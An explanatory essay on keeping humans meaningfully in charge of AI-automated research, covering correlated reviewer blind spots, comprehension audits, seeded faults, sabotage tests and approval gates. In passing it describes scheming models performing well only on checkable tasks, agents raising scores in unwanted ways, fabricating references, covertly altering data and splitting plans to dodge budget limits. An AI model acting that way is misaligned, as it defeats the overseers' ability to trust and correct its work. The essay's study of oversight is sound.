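A worse reviewer with different weaknesses is more useful here than another copy of a good one. If a tired person misses 40% of flaws, independently of what the two AI reviewers miss, adding that person lowers the share of missed flaws from 5.3% to 2.1%. Adding a third copy of the AI lowers it only to 5.01%. People can therefore still be useful after AI reviewers outperform them, provided they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. If they defer to the AI, they will also miss the flaws it misses.

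Comparing the reviewers' findings doesn't reveal a shared blind spot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times, and software engineers have used the same method to estimate the number of bugs. If there are 1,000 flaws and two independent reviewers each find 900, they will have about 810 in common. The estimate is then 900 × 900 ÷ 810 = 1,000, which is correct. If neither reviewer can see 50 of the flaws but each still finds 900, they will have about 853 in common, and the estimate falls to 950. It leaves out the 50 flaws neither can see, while the higher agreement between the reviewers looks reassuring.

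The 5% is invented, and nobody has published a figure for the AI reviewers that leading companies use. Measuring it would take a set of flaws found by other means, such as a failed product or a long human investigation. Companies can also reduce the overlap by using a reviewer from a different developer. This probably helps less than they would hope, since developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods.

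### Judging the output or the process behind it

Everything so far assumes that a reviewer examines the work itself. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls this output-focused evaluation and distinguishes it from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced the work. For example, a physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while someone who knows no string theory can still look into the professors who wrote it and how their colleagues reviewed it.

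People usually combine checking the work with evidence about whether its author can be trusted. An employer who reads an employee's code may be able to find innocent mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones. This is good enough if the employer also has good reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding anything. Carlsmith observes that such evidence is harder to get when the author is an AI. Reading an agent's plan as carefully as a colleague's may therefore give less assurance.

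Researchers can study the process in two main ways. They can test how an AI system behaves on tasks people can check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on tasks people can't. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level, see how well it does on the second, and make a cautious guess about the third. Anthropic's April experiment with weak teachers and stronger students took this approach. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. A scheming model could make the behavioural evidence misleading by doing well only on tasks that people can check, so Carlsmith considers detecting scheming an especially important part of judging the process.

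An agent's record of approved plans is also evidence about the process, though rather weak. It shows that the agent has satisfied reviewers on past tasks, but optimisation pressure would produce the same record.

Scalable oversight tries to improve the judgement of the output. Its aim is to use AI systems to help people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone. In one version, people and AI systems break a hard question into easier ones. The question "Does this experiment show that the method improves mathematical ability?" could become:

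- Do any of the test questions appear in the training data?
- Did the agent complete all the runs that the plan promised?
- Do the test questions measure mathematical ability?

In another version, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the debate. A judge who would not have thought to check for contaminated test data might recognise the problem once one of the systems points it out.

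The list shows one limit that Bowkis and colleagues identify. A program can answer the first two questions, but the third calls for judgement, and experts may disagree about it. They also object that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when each is only a probability and the uncertainties are correlated, as with the ten papers. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how far this is true of safety research.

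Carlsmith suspects no amount of such help would let a large team of crowd workers evaluate a new piece of string theory. Expert reviewers might be in the same position with an AI system far more capable than they are. But he is more hopeful about evaluating research at the level of the best human experts, which is a much closer target. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they need it to automate any complicated job. That effort may go mostly to products that make money, though, and come too late for safety research.

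### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

Mathematics is the field best suited to machine review. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

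Formal proofs are written as code in a language like Lean, which expresses definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program called a proof checker can verify every step using fixed rules of logic. Fatigue and confident prose don't affect its results. It also has no training in common with the AI system that wrote the proof, so the problem of shared blind spots nearly disappears. Checking the output is enough to verify the proof itself, whether or not that system is trustworthy.

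About 400 of the manuscripts had no such code, and readers had to judge those in the ordinary way. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof checker will reject any step that the error makes invalid.

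A proof checker may not catch a sign error in the theorem or in a definition. It establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but it can't check whether these express what the mathematician meant. For example, a checker would accept a valid proof that "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square", because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A person who saw only that the proof had passed might think that somebody had discovered something new about primes.

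A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. These are often short, perhaps half a page for a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. This suits an overloaded reviewer, who can spend all their time on what was claimed and none on whether each step is valid. Checking the proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, but proving an unimportant theorem does little harm.

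Few research plans can be divided up so neatly. A plan claims that certain experiments will answer a question, and that isn't a theorem. A program can confirm that the code runs, that the budget adds up and that the training and test data don't overlap. It can't confirm that a test of honesty measures honesty. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, and his categories suggest where AI review will work best:

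| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did a measurement improve? | Making training code run faster |
| Normal science | Does the explanation fit the data, and what does it predict? | Finding out why a method fails on large models |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Deciding what would count as evidence that a model is safe |

Carlsmith groups mathematics with normal science, because people already have reliable ways to judge it, and is fairly optimistic about automating both normal science and "number go up" research. Even "number go up" research, the easiest kind, needs care, since the agents in Anthropic's April experiment raised their score in ways that nobody wanted. Companies also have the most reason to automate it, because it covers much of the work that makes models more capable. Conceptual research has the weakest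 checks, and Carlsmith thinks people have been much worse at agreeing about it.

### Whether people should eventually stop reviewing

If AI reviewers keep improving, the argument for dropping human review will get stronger. Bowkis and colleagues set out and criticise a plan for automating safety research that gives agents primary responsibility once they outperform people at all the relevant tasks. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

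The earlier example of 1,000 plans, 20 of them flawed, shows why handing review to AI systems might be reasonable. The careful reviewer's half-hour checks were worth the time if a missed flaw wasted more than about 31 hours. Suppose AI reviewers have already removed all but one of the flawed plans. At the same rates as before, the person still spends about 500 hours reading and refuses 14 sound plans, for an 80% chance of stopping the flawed one. A missed flaw now has to waste about 625 hours to justify the review, even if refusing sound plans does no harm. In most small experiments a flaw would waste less than that, so a company that insisted on reviewing them by hand would be wasting its experts' time.

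It is hard to know that only one flawed plan remains. If the number comes from the AI reviewers, it leaves out any flaws they all miss. If they all miss the same 5% of flaws, one of the 20 original flaws would go unfound no matter how many of them looked. This hardly matters in one batch of ordinary experiments, but it matters a great deal if the flaw is in a safety test that the company will use for every later model. The decision to hand over review also depends on knowing that agents outperform people at the relevant tasks, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this for conceptual research.

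Carlsmith suggests that people could also review research while it goes ahead, and step in only when they find a problem. A company could then keep people involved without slowing down much, even after agents had become better researchers than humans. Almost nothing is lost by reviewing a cheap experiment this way if nobody uses its results until the review is done. The approach doesn't work for a step that can't be undone, such as releasing a model's parameters to the public, because other people would already have the files by the time a reviewer objected.

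## Testing whether the approver understands

A person reviewing ongoing research has to recognise a problem before they can step in, which is hard if they don't understand the work. Counts of approvals, comments and blocked actions don't show whether the approver understood the work. Finding out requires testing approvers directly, and someone first has to decide how much understanding is enough.

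### Whether there is a minimum

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a minimum level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. The person still approves things but can no longer govern the system. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, and say that staying above it takes three abilities:

- **Verification:** finding contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI system's output, even when it reads well.
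- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning behind the output under time pressure, without AI help.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high to continue.

Strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. But an approver doesn't need to be able to do the whole job by hand. A software developer, for example, can forget a language's syntax and still reason about what a program assumes and how it could fail.

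Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of declining steadily, because AI help hides the loss of understanding. On ordinary days, the tests pass and the work gets done whether or not anyone understands it. When something unusual goes wrong, someone has to work out which assumption failed. This explains why a company might discover the loss suddenly, but the loss itself could still have been gradual.

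The three abilities do give some reason to expect a steep fall. If a problem calls for all three, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the person can handle 73% of such problems. That share drops to 34% if each ability works 70% of the time, and to about 13% at 50%. However, there is no obvious point in this decline at which oversight becomes meaningless.

Lin and colleagues give no measured value for the threshold, and neither does the closest experiment. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short program alone and another with an AI chat assistant. The participants didn't know that a test of understanding would follow. The researchers then planted faults in both programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants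 to find them. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written alone, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

An average difference of 11% doesn't look like a collapse, though it could hide a few people who had lost track completely. The programs were also only one function long, so there was little to keep track of.

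Any threshold would also depend on the fault, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed most of the silent defects on one task and hardly any on another. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes adequate understanding depend on who needs it, what it concerns and what it is for. Lin and colleagues likewise define their threshold separately for each field, role and way of using AI. So it may be more useful to think of the threshold as a pass mark that somebody has to choose, as in a driving test, because neither understanding nor driving ability has a natural cut-off.

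Lin and colleagues would have an institution write down what the responsible person must understand, how to check it without AI help, and what failure would look like. For software, the checks they suggest include diagnosing a planted bug and tracing the cause of a past incident. One sign of failure is that the person now debugs by asking the AI again. They don't say who would run the checks at an AI company or what would happen to the research if somebody failed.

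### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits with consequences. A comprehension audit is an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The proposal calls for outside experts to conduct it, though a company could also use its own audit team.

The auditors follow the company's projects and choose contributions to audit, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model learns. They pick some at random and others because of a warning sign, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments become sparser. They then study the code, logs and decision records without telling the team. If the risk looks low or the records show that people engaged with the work, they can drop the audit and explain why in a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random.

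The team learns about the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting. The meeting must happen soon enough that people can't learn the material beforehand, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days. If the team misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting happens. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can require anyone else who had a significant role to attend.

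The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work. The auditors prepare topics in advance and ask further questions when an answer seems weak.

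They expect three depths of understanding:

| Depth | What it covers | Example question about a training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team reached its decisions | What data did each model learn from? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Which runs failed, and what did you do about them? |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Why did this data make the model better? |

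Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything. This is realistic for a large project, but three people could each understand a third of an experiment without noticing that the parts don't fit. The grading partly guards against this, because somebody has to explain how the parts work together.

The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers a gap in a less important area, or one left by a colleague who has quit, and sets a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap, or a pattern of smaller gaps in an important area, means a failure. The contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can then appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that appealing doesn't give the team more time to study.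 Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

After a failed audit, the team stops developing the contribution. The company also pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows in a follow-up that it has closed the gap. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and the company must roll back the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid the company to discipline individuals or mark them down in performance reviews over a failed audit, since people who fear for their jobs have good reason to hide what they don't know.

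### A pass and a failure

In an invented example, an agent proposes a filter that removes near-duplicate documents from a model's training data. The agent trains one small model on the full data and another on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data scores 66% on a set of science questions, and the other scores 61%. The team approves the filter for the next large training run.

An auditor asks whether the filtered model had less text to learn from. In the passing version, an engineer explains that the filter removed a fifth of the text, and that the agent made up the difference by going over the remaining text again. To check whether the repetition alone could explain the gain, she had asked for a third run in which the agent removed a random fifth instead. That model scored 61%. When the auditor asks why removing duplicates helps with science questions in particular, she says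 that nobody on the team knows. She still passes, because an approver needs only a limited understanding of what causes a model's behaviour.

In the version that fails, the engineer also says that both models learned from the same amount of text. The auditor asks to see where the code ensures this. The engineer opens the file and finds something nobody in the room knew: the agent topped up the filtered data with documents from another source, including science textbooks. The textbooks might account for the whole gain, so the large training run has to wait until the team has separated the effect of the filtering from that of the added documents and can explain the result.

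Both teams could have given the same correct answer to the first question, and only the follow-up exposed the difference between them. This is one reason to prefer an oral examination to a questionnaire.

### How many audits are enough

If a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose that 10% would fail. Each audit then has a 90% chance of turning up nothing, and the chance that 22 in a row turn up nothing is 0.9^22, or about 9.8%. So 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The formula gives these numbers for other cases:

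| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect a systematic loss of understanding, and the last row shows that this takes fairly few audits. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem. Rare failures take many more audits to find, unless the auditors can guess where to look. If warning signs lead them to contributions that fail 20% of the time instead of 10%, 11 audits are enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure. But the failure rate in those contributions will be higher than the company's overall rate, so the auditors still need some random audits to follow the trend.

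The formula assumes that the auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. The second assumption could easily be false in practice, because auditors need time to learn a team's systems and may prefer to do several audits in each team they know. Suppose 22 audits cover only five teams, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it. The auditors have then in effect made five checks, and their chance of finding a failure drops from 90% to 41%.

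Even if 22 random audits find no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The audits would also miss most individual failures. A company with 1,000 contributions a quarter and a 10% failure rate has 100 that nobody understands well enough, and 22 random audits would catch about two of them. The other 98 go ahead unless the result prompts a wider check.

### What a pilot would cost and show

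Nobody had piloted comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026, and no company had publicly reported a pilot by early December. All claims about how well the audits would work are therefore predictions.

The proposed pilot would have no power to stop any research. Two full-time auditors would spend two weeks learning the company's systems, then conduct about two audits a week, completing 22 in roughly three months. This would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. Four employees would attend a 90-minute meeting for each audit, which adds up to 132 hours of staff time, or about 150 including time to read the reports. The estimate excludes the time the company would spend training the auditors and giving them access.

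One success criterion is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of topic ratings. This is weaker than it sounds, because if each auditor passed a random 95% of topics without listening to the answers, they would still agree about 90% of the time. A better measure would be how often they agree on the topics that at least one of them failed.

Bodkin and colleagues also concede that if a pilot finds no gaps, the staff may understand their work well or the audits may be bad at finding gaps. A pilot could separate these explanations by including people known not to understand the work. For example, an engineer could study another team's experiment for one day and then sit the examination as if the experiment were their own. If the auditors pass that engineer, a clean result for everybody else is little evidence that they understand their work.

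### Seeded faults

A comprehension audit tests people after they have approved the work, while a seeded fault, a known flaw placed in the work on purpose, tests the approval itself. If the fault is a flawed plan in the ordinary queue, someone has to withdraw it before any of it runs. Anthropic used seeded faults when it slipped dangerous commands into coding sessions, and Oertel and colleagues did so when they planted faults in participants' code.

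Seeded faults can also give an estimate of how many real flaws the reviewers missed:

real flaws in total ≈ real flaws found ÷ share of seeded flaws found

In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the careful reviewer found 16 real flaws. If she also caught eight of ten seeded flaws, the estimated total would be 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 real flaws, four of which she missed. Ten seeded plans are too few for a precise estimate. Catching eight of ten is consistent with a true catch rate from 49% to 94%, and catching 40 of 50 only narrows the range to 67% to 89%. Reviewing those 50 extra plans at half an hour each would take 25 hours.

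The estimate also assumes that seeded flaws are as hard to find as real ones, so a company can inflate its score by planting easy ones. If the reviewer had caught 95% of the seeded flaws and the same 16 real ones, the company would estimate that only about one real flaw had escaped. Reviewers can also game the test by learning what planted flaws look like or by refusing more plans, so the company should count how many sound plans they refuse. It would help if somebody outside the team chose the flaws, preferably from mistakes that reviewers have missed before.

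Chan and colleagues propose a related test for deliberate sabotage. The company tells an AI system to subvert research in a sealed copy of its working environment, for example by manipulating test results, and measures what share of the attempts its oversight catches. This tests the whole arrangement, including automatic monitors, so the share caught could be high even if none of the people involved understood the research.

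The same problem arises with ordinary seeded faults when reviewers have AI help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often AI systems detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with a single error, the detection rate rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model in July 2026. A reviewer with such a tool might stop nearly every seeded plan without understanding any of them. The company should let reviewers keep their usual tools if it only wants to know whether flawed plans get through, but it has to take the AI tool away to learn whether reviewers could manage when the tool is wrong.

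### Defects, hours and decision records

Companies can also learn from real flaws that escaped review. Chan and colleagues propose comparing defect rates across levels of review. To do this, a company would take a random sample of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and records of how a training run was monitored. It would note how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review, before use or after use. Because agents really make these flaws, the company doesn't have to guess what a realistic one looks like.

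The results arrive late, though, and cover only flaws that somebody eventually notices. A contaminated safety test might never be counted. A company could also improve its record by defining "defect" narrowly or by checking less carefully after release. An independent team rechecking a random sample would make both harder.

Time spent on review is quicker to measure and can expose the worst cases. A reviewer who approved 200 ten-page plans in four working hours had about a minute for each, so she can't have read them. Long times prove much less, because anyone can leave a plan open while doing something else.

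A short quiz would be harder to fake than time on screen. In an experiment on reading code, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used four multiple-choice questions on each piece of code, covering things like its structure and what it would do when run. Participants could still see the code while answering, but the two to three minutes allowed were too short for anyone who had put off reading it. A company could adapt this for approval points by asking about the plan's data and stopping rule. It would have to prevent the use of AI assistants during the quiz, and approvers would probably start to read for the questions they expected.

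For the largest decisions, such as launching a training run, Chan and colleagues suggest including a survey in the sign-off. The survey would cover whether an AI system drew up the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and how people oversaw it. A company could learn from these records that its executives were increasingly choosing from lists that agents had written, but not whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so it would be sensible to check some answers against the logs of the agents involved.

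### Objections to comprehension audits

Some developers doubt that people need to understand AI-written code. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) recommends treating the code as a black box and building tests rigorous enough that any code that passes can be trusted. This works for formal mathematical proofs and much ordinary software. Research is harder because the test itself is often in doubt. In the invented audit, the filtered model did score five points higher, and no further test of the model would have revealed that the textbooks might be responsible.

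Another objection is that nobody, including their developers, fully understands modern AI models. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes building a model as "sort of growing it". Bodkin and colleagues answer that the audits only require contributors to explain the design, code, decisions and results, as human researchers have always had to, and not why a model behaves as it does. They compare the audits with the licensing examinations for pilots and nuclear plant operators, but acknowledge that those fields have much better theory.

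This makes the audits feasible, but it also means they don't cover some of the greatest dangers. A team could explain every step of its training process without knowing that the process had taught the model to hide bad behaviour. On these questions, contributors need only understand as much as the rest of the industry does, which is a low bar if the whole industry understands very little.

Approvers may also cram for an audit. Short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers make this harder, but an AI system can now write a good briefing on an unfamiliar codebase within minutes. If cramming hid half of all failures, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 5%, and the auditors would need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding a failure. The harm is mostly to the measurement, because an approver who crams does end up understanding the work better.

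Auditors who depend on the company they examine for income or access have a reason to be lenient, and there are only a few leading AI companies they could work for instead. Internal auditors may also face pressure from managers before a release. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits, in which the company can't choose its auditor, a strong protection. Comprehension audits would also need unusually deep access. They would require at least the second of the four levels of assurance that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines for outside audits of AI companies, with auditors inside the company for months.

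How much the audits would slow research is harder to estimate than how much time a pilot would take. Four people can easily spare 90 minutes, but a failed audit could hold up a large training run. Wrongly failed audits would add to the delays. If auditors failed 2% of the work that people did understand, a company where everybody understood everything would still have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm in 22 audits. The largest delay would probably come before any audit, because people would need time to understand what their agents had done. The audits are meant to make people do this, so a company can't avoid the delay without losing the benefit. Bodkin and colleagues accept that companies may weaken the audits to keep up with rivals, and think the best remedy would be a rule that binds all of them.

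Finally, people who understand their work can still judge it badly. Gaube and colleagues hold that the ability to intervene also depends on authority and willingness. A comprehension audit tests neither, so an engineer who knowingly approved a contaminated test to meet a deadline could still pass.

Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit and illustrate it with a fictional case. An engineer gets a strange result on a test of a model that is nearly ready for release. She runs the test again, gets a normal score and reports only the second result. She can explain what she did and which causes she considered, but admits she can't justify leaving out the first run. The auditors pass her and recommend more rigour. They reserve failure for people who can't explain their work, partly so that nobody has a reason to hide mistakes. But a pass doesn't delay anything, so the company could still release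 the model based on a score its auditors thought poorly supported.

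## Who can refuse a plan, and at what point

In that fictional case, the auditors knew the score was poorly supported but had no authority to hold back the release. Reviewers need the power to refuse a plan as well as an understanding of it, and they need it early enough for a refusal to matter. A company with little review time has to decide which work must wait for a person's approval, who gives it, and what happens if they don't respond.

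### Making a refusal stick

A reviewer's authority is easy to get around. Suppose each reviewer refuses 80% of flawed plans, and a team can send a refused plan to somebody else. If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that a flawed plan gets through within three attempts is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The chance of approval is 20% with one attempt, but an agent can reword and resubmit a refused plan many times with little effort. The company could prevent plans from getting through this way by keeping every refusal attached to the plan, so that the next reviewer sees the objection, and by letting only a more senior person overrule it. That person shouldn't be a manager whose deadline depends on the result.

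The company must also decide what happens to a plan when no reviewer responds. If plans start automatically unless somebody objects within a day, reviewers who can read only 20 of 200 plans will in effect approve the other 180 unread. If each plan needs a reviewer's approval to start, those 180 wait. This slows research, but the delay is visible, and the team that wants the result has to get a reviewer to read its plan.

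Many Claude Code users avoided its permission requests by writing standing rules or switching the checks off, and researchers who wait a week for an answer would be tempted to do something similar. So a company should probably apply the rule at only a few approval points, and enforce it with software that prevents unapproved jobs from starting.

With fewer requests, each one can also look different from routine work. This should make people more attentive, according to Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue, but it hasn't been tested as a remedy here. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment looked like any other request, so we can't tell from the result whether a different format would have made people stop and think.

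### Which decisions should wait

A company can rate plans by how much harm a flaw could do, how much the work costs, and how hard it would be to undo. A plan often rates high on one of these and low on another. A safety test may cost $50 and be easy to repeat, yet a flaw in it could make a dangerous model look safe for years. A large training run may cost millions and harm nobody. A plan should therefore get a full reading if it rates high on any one of the three, because averaging them would give the safety test a low rating despite the harm it could do.

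The sorting should rely on facts a program can check, such as the budget, the systems the agents can reach, and where the output will go, rather than on the agent's own description of the risk. The budget limit should also apply to the whole project, since an agent could otherwise split one expensive plan into fifty cheap ones.

Some plans that take little compute become important later. Testing a data filter on a small model matters little until somebody wants to use the filter in the next large training run. The company could let the small test run without approval and require approval just before the large run. The reviewer would then have results to look at. At Stanford, seeing results led reviewers to notice missing comparisons and poor measures.

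### Two hundred plans in 600 minutes

Suppose 200 plans arrive in a day, and five reviewers have a combined 600 minutes to review them. Suppose also that eight of the plans could do serious harm or can't be undone, 22 are merely expensive, and 170 are cheap, reversible and isolated from outside systems.

| Kind of plan | Plans | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could do serious harm, or irreversible | 8 | Reviewers read all 8 in full before work starts | 240 |
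| Expensive only | 22 | Reviewers read 6 in full before work starts; 16 wait | 180 |
| Cheap, reversible and sealed off | 170 | All start within a fixed budget; reviewers read a random 4 in full | 120 |
| Check of the sorting | – | Reviewers look at 60 of the "cheap" plans for a minute each | 60 |

Without a limit on intake, the queue of expensive plans would grow by 80 in a five-day week. The company could give its research groups six review places a day and let them decide which plans to submit. Plans that don't get a place lapse, and nobody may treat them as approved. Dangerous plans take priority, so if 12 arrive in a day instead of eight, the reviewers read all 12 and only two of the expensive ones.

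This stops fewer flawed plans than reading 20 at random. If 2% of each kind are flawed and a full reading catches 80% of the flaws, the reviewers stop 5.6% of the flawed plans before they start, compared with 8% for the random 20. But the flaws do very different amounts of damage. If a flaw does 100 units of damage in a dangerous plan, 10 in an expensive one and 1 in a cheap one, the sorted readings prevent 58% of the expected damage, while the random ones still prevent 8%.

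Most of that advantage depends on sorting the plans correctly. Suppose half of the dangerous plans are mistakenly sorted among the cheap ones. Reviewers would then prevent only 34% of the damage, even if they spent the freed time on other expensive plans. The four random readings would include a misplaced plan about once every 11 working days, and by then about 44 dangerous plans would have started unread. The one-minute checks would reach at least one misplaced plan on 82% of days, but they help only if the mistake is visible in a minute, for example because a "sealed off" plan asks for internet access.

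### An experiment with three gates

The best evidence that well-placed refusals improve research done by AI comes from social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of organising Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper.

In the constrained system, the model did only the reasoning. Fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the work at three gates. The person chose the research question at the first gate, before seeing any estimates, reviewed the identification strategy (the argument for why the data can separate cause from coincidence) at the second, and decided whether to publish at the third. In the unconstrained system, the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and the work moved from stage to stage without approval. The reasoning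 agents in both systems had identical prompts.

Each system completed 100 runs, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts judged every run by majority vote, without knowing which system had produced it.

| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical failure | 72% | 16% |
| Question could be answered with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Credible identification strategy | 31% | 65% |
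| Results, text and references consistent | 29% | 78% |

Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the unconstrained runs and three of the constrained ones.

In the table, 35% of the 100 constrained runs lacked a credible identification strategy, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 runs must therefore have lacked a credible strategy without counting as failures. This is possible because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person found a serious flaw and refused to approve publication.

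That is a sensible way to measure whether bad claims get out, but it makes the gates look better than they are. A gatekeeper who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero, and one who refused half of the unconstrained runs at random would have cut the failure rate from 72% to about 36%. Readers could better assess the gatekeepers' judgement if the result included a count of the sound studies they turned away.

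### What the gates added

The drop from 72% to 16% combines the gates with the fixed code. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination. These are the failure rates:

| | No gates | Three gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the data and statistics code | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed code | 35% | 20% |

The gates alone lowered the failure rate from 70% to 45%. Fixed code alone lowered it more, from 70% to 35%, and adding the gates to the fixed code lowered it to 20%.

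With 20 runs per cell, it is uncertain how much the gates helped. If they had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 70% and 45% would still appear about one time in five. Averaged over both rows, the failure rate was 20 percentage points lower with the gates, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 40 points. The fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 points on average, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

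Zhu and colleagues see a tentative sign that gates and fixed code reinforce each other, because removing both does more damage than removing each one separately does in total. But in percentage points, the gates prevented fewer failures with fixed code (15 points) than without it (25 points), which suggests that the two measures partly catch the same mistakes. In proportional terms, the gates cut failures by more with fixed code (43%) than without it (36%). Twenty runs per cell are too few to settle which description is better.

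AI agents in the constrained system prepared the approval decisions, so the gates weren't purely human either. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent at each gate or whether different people would have decided differently.

One run shows why the position of a gate matters. The system proposed to study whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme reduced inflammation by comparing rural residents with city dwellers before and after the scheme began. The plan passed the first gate, which was reasonable. Running the fixed code then showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't show the insurance's effect. Early drafts played this down, and the person refused only at the publication gate. A reviewer who saw only the plan could have asked for the check but couldn't have known its result.

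The benefit was largest on the most obscure dataset, a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that gates help most where the data are unfamiliar to the model. Only this dataset supports that pattern, because gains on the other three didn't increase with obscurity. The gain was smaller on a Chinese retirement survey than on the UK Biobank, which appears in over three times as many publications.

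A company couldn't put three gates on every plan. Two hundred plans would need 600 decisions, which leaves the five reviewers one minute for each. A run in this experiment took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar, so reading a plan carefully would often have cost more than running the study.

Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for how much of a reviewer's effort should go to a gate on one stage of the work, with the rest going to general supervision:

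share = (1 ÷ g) × ln(c × n × g ÷ s)

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces at that stage, g is the productivity of effort at the gate, s is the productivity of general supervision, and c describes how tightly output quality clusters. If c × n × g is no larger than s, the best share is zero and the stage needs no gate. With c = 2 and g and s both equal to 4, the best share is 17% for one candidate and 75% for ten, so gates become more valuable when an agent tries many versions and picks one. This result follows from the model's assumption that every extra candidate adds work that only a gate can reduce, which the experiment did not test.

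### An evaluator inside Anthropic

A company's own reviewers can refuse a plan only as long as the company lets them. An outsider might be harder to pressure, and METR's work at Anthropic is the closest look so far at what an outsider can do.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on August 12 and ended on October 29, and took as much staff time as two and a half people working full time. METR's team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on staffing,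 AI use and the computing power spent on training, but Lorica notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

METR estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

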